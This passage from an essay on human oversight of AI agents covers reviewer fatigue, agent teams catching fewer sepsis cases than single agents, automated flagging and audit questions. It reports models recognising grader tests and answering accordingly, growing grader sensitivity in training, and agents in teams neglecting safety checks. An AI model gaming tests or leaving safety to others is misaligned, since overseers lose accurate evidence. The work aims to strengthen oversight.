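Their paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. Much of that research is about people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised an agent. For example, they cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which does not measure whether anyone became worse at catching errors. The Polish endoscopists' results are more relevant, but the wider evidence on skill loss is inconsistent.

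The slogan also combines tiredness with lost skill, though they need different remedies. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, probably because they had become tired or bored, and a break might have restored their attention. But an engineer who had written no code for three years would need practice, because a break would not restore the lost knowledge.

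In the experiment with silent defects, however, participants fixed more defects after they saw their earlier results, which suggests that people who supervise an agent can improve within a session if they learn what they missed. The greater danger may be that supervisors never find out what they missed, as is usual when harm is rare.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop through training as a possibility. Højmark and colleagues' results make it more plausible, because their model became more sensitive to the grader as training went on. But the grader in their documents was automated, and they did not study approvals from tired people.

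Critics can reply that better design would prevent the damage. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, since their complaint is about how companies build and use agents now. They suggest, among other things, that organisations:

- have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- plant known errors, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training
- rotate people between work with AI and work without it
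- keep anyone who benefits from the agent's output from approving it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also calls the design of the overseer's work an overlooked part of oversight. The World Economic Forum article, like Bainbridge, recommends regular practice without the automation. Half a day each week would take up 10 per cent of a reviewer's time, which is a small share if it keeps the reviewer able to do the job.

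Some of these measures have experimental support, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them together on people overseeing agents. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reports that training overseers and showing them confidence scores have helped inconsistently. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that curb over-reliance and that measuring reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance.

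The reply therefore refutes the claim that oversight must degrade the overseer, but it does not show that any particular design works. An organisation that relies on better design still has to measure whether its reviewers catch more.

### AI reviewers and checks that fail together

An organisation could avoid tired reviewers by using other AI agents, which can read every line of a log at any hour. But AI reviewers may be more prone than people to failing together, because several agents may run on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents in teams can also leave safety to one another, much as people do.

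One study compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritise safety over cost.

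| Claude model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap in this task. It had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. An organisation therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

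Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem after discovering it. These three behaviours statistically explained 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task, but explained the gap less well in the news task.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate review agents, reviews by fellow coders and by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

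Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for making sure the finished program was safe, and could change any file, including those written by other coders. Averaged across the models, teams with a safety lead had a sepsis detection rate 26 points higher than ordinary teams. When the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone, the gain was 32 points. This combination was the most reliable in both tasks, although it closed only part of the gap for one model in the news task.

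The study is limited evidence about AI reviewers. Its agents were cooperating and had no instructions to deceive anyone, so it does not show how well a safety lead would catch a deceptive colleague. All the models were from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers. Another Claude model read the transcripts to judge whether the agents had tested for harm, found it and tried to fix it.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to count three AI reviews as three independent checks. Most of the expected benefit of the extra reviews can disappear, as it can when a second approver usually follows the first. Using a different model for review should help, but the organisation would need to test whether the two models miss the same things.

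People can also leave a job to each other. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) applied their framework for human oversight to a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the system's two official overseers. One named person should therefore be responsible for the safety of the whole result and have the power to stop it.

### Sending fewer cases to a person

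If a person has to click "approve" for every action an AI system takes, habitual approval is the same problem as it is with human fraud, because the number of routine requests causes it. But an organisation has more ways to reduce that number with an AI system than with human fraudsters.

An organisation can often make an AI system's actions reversible. If software keeps a copy of every deleted file for 30 days, the person who approves a deletion is no longer the last safeguard, because someone can still restore the file. Payments and data sent outside the organisation are much harder to recover, so a reviewer should have time to examine them before they are sent. Sorting actions this way lets people concentrate on the few that are hard to undo.

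The organisation can also run the same system on the same case hundreds of times while changing one detail, which a bank cannot do with a fraudster. Højmark and colleagues did this with about 300 tries for each condition. But such tests are less informative if the system recognises them. Højmark and colleagues give examples, chosen for illustration, of models that identified a question about graders as a test and answered accordingly.

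An automatic check can do the first review. Suppose it flags 89 per cent of harmful actions and 0.4 per cent of safe ones, the rates used earlier for coding agents. Over 200 working days, it would flag about 400 of the 100,000 actions assigned to the reviewer, or two a day. Still only about one flagged action in 450 would be harmful, but the reviewer could spend half an hour on each case instead of less than a minute.

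If the software holds every action it flags and a human reviewer decides which to release, the reviewer cannot catch anything the software missed. The reviewer can only release safe actions that the software stopped by mistake, along with some harmful ones.

| What happens to flagged actions | Harmful actions stopped | Working days between harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocks them all | 89% | About 1,820 |
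| Reviewer releases 10% of the harmful ones | 80% | About 1,010 |
| Reviewer releases 30% of the harmful ones | 62% | About 530 |

The reviewer may still be worth having, because blocking 400 safe actions could stop useful work. But that benefit is convenience, and a safety argument that counts the reviewer as extra protection is wrong, because the reviewer reduces protection. To add protection, the reviewer would also have to look for harm among actions the software did not flag.

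The 89 per cent figure is also likely to be too high for a deceptive system, because it comes from clearly dangerous commands that researchers wrote without trying to make them look harmless.

### What an auditor should ask to see

A safety argument is a written case, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It may rely on a reviewer to catch a certain share of harmful actions. In the 500-action example, an organisation that assumed a 90 per cent catch rate would expect one harmful action to get through every 2,000 working days. If reviewers caught only 13.6 per cent, one would get through every 231, nearly nine times as often.

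*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight works. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has had training and that the system has a stop button. An empirical test measures whether overseers detect errors and step in. Checklists take little effort but can miss ineffective oversight, while tests require time and expertise, and their results may not apply to another workplace. The researchers suggest combining the two, adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt.

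That may be enough for a low-risk system. But if a safety argument relies on a reviewer to catch harm, it needs a test of whether reviewers do catch it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

Gaube and colleagues' framework can help an auditor decide what to examine. To notice a problem, overseers must have the relevant information, detect the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and a suitable action must be available in time. The auditor could turn these conditions into the following questions.

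1. What can the reviewer stop? The auditor should see whether risky actions wait for a decision or have already taken effect. If the reviewer can only release actions that software has blocked, the argument should not credit them with catching more harm.

2. Where does the reviewer's evidence come from? The reviewer needs the original logs and results as well as the system's summary. The auditor should confirm that the system cannot alter those logs, and look at a sample of cases to see whether reviewers opened them.

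3. Which work can the reviewer judge without the AI system? The organisation should show recent results from unaided work of the same kind. If reviewers cannot judge some of the work, the argument needs another safeguard for that part.

4. What share of seeded harmful actions did reviewers catch? The tests should take place during normal work, without warning, and the organisation should report false alarms and give results separately for each type of harm. If reviewers caught 72 of 80, their true rate for that kind of test is probably between 81 and 95 per cent. A cautious auditor would use 81.

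5. How does performance change with workload? The auditor should compare results from the start and end of a shift, and from quiet and busy days. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises for more complicated actions. If reviewers spend 40 seconds on everything, they are probably not examining the difficult cases properly.

6. Can the reviewer say no? The auditor should ask for examples of actions that reviewers stopped, including harmless ones, and find out what happened to the reviewers afterwards. A reviewer whose bonus depends on finishing projects quickly has a reason to approve.

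7. Which other safeguards could fail at the same time? An AI reviewer running on the same model as the agent may make the same mistake, and so may a person who relies on that reviewer's summary. The organisation should test the safeguards on the same set of harmful actions and report how many got past all of them. Multiplying their separate miss rates is not enough.

8. When did the organisation last repeat the tests? Langer, Lazar and Baum note that nobody has settled how often to do so. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest repeating them whenever the developer trains the model further, because a later version can behave better under one set of beliefs and much worse under another. A change of reviewers or a large rise in workload is also a good reason.

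If the organisation cannot answer the fourth question, the auditor should assume the reviewer catches nothing and check whether the rest of the safety argument still holds.
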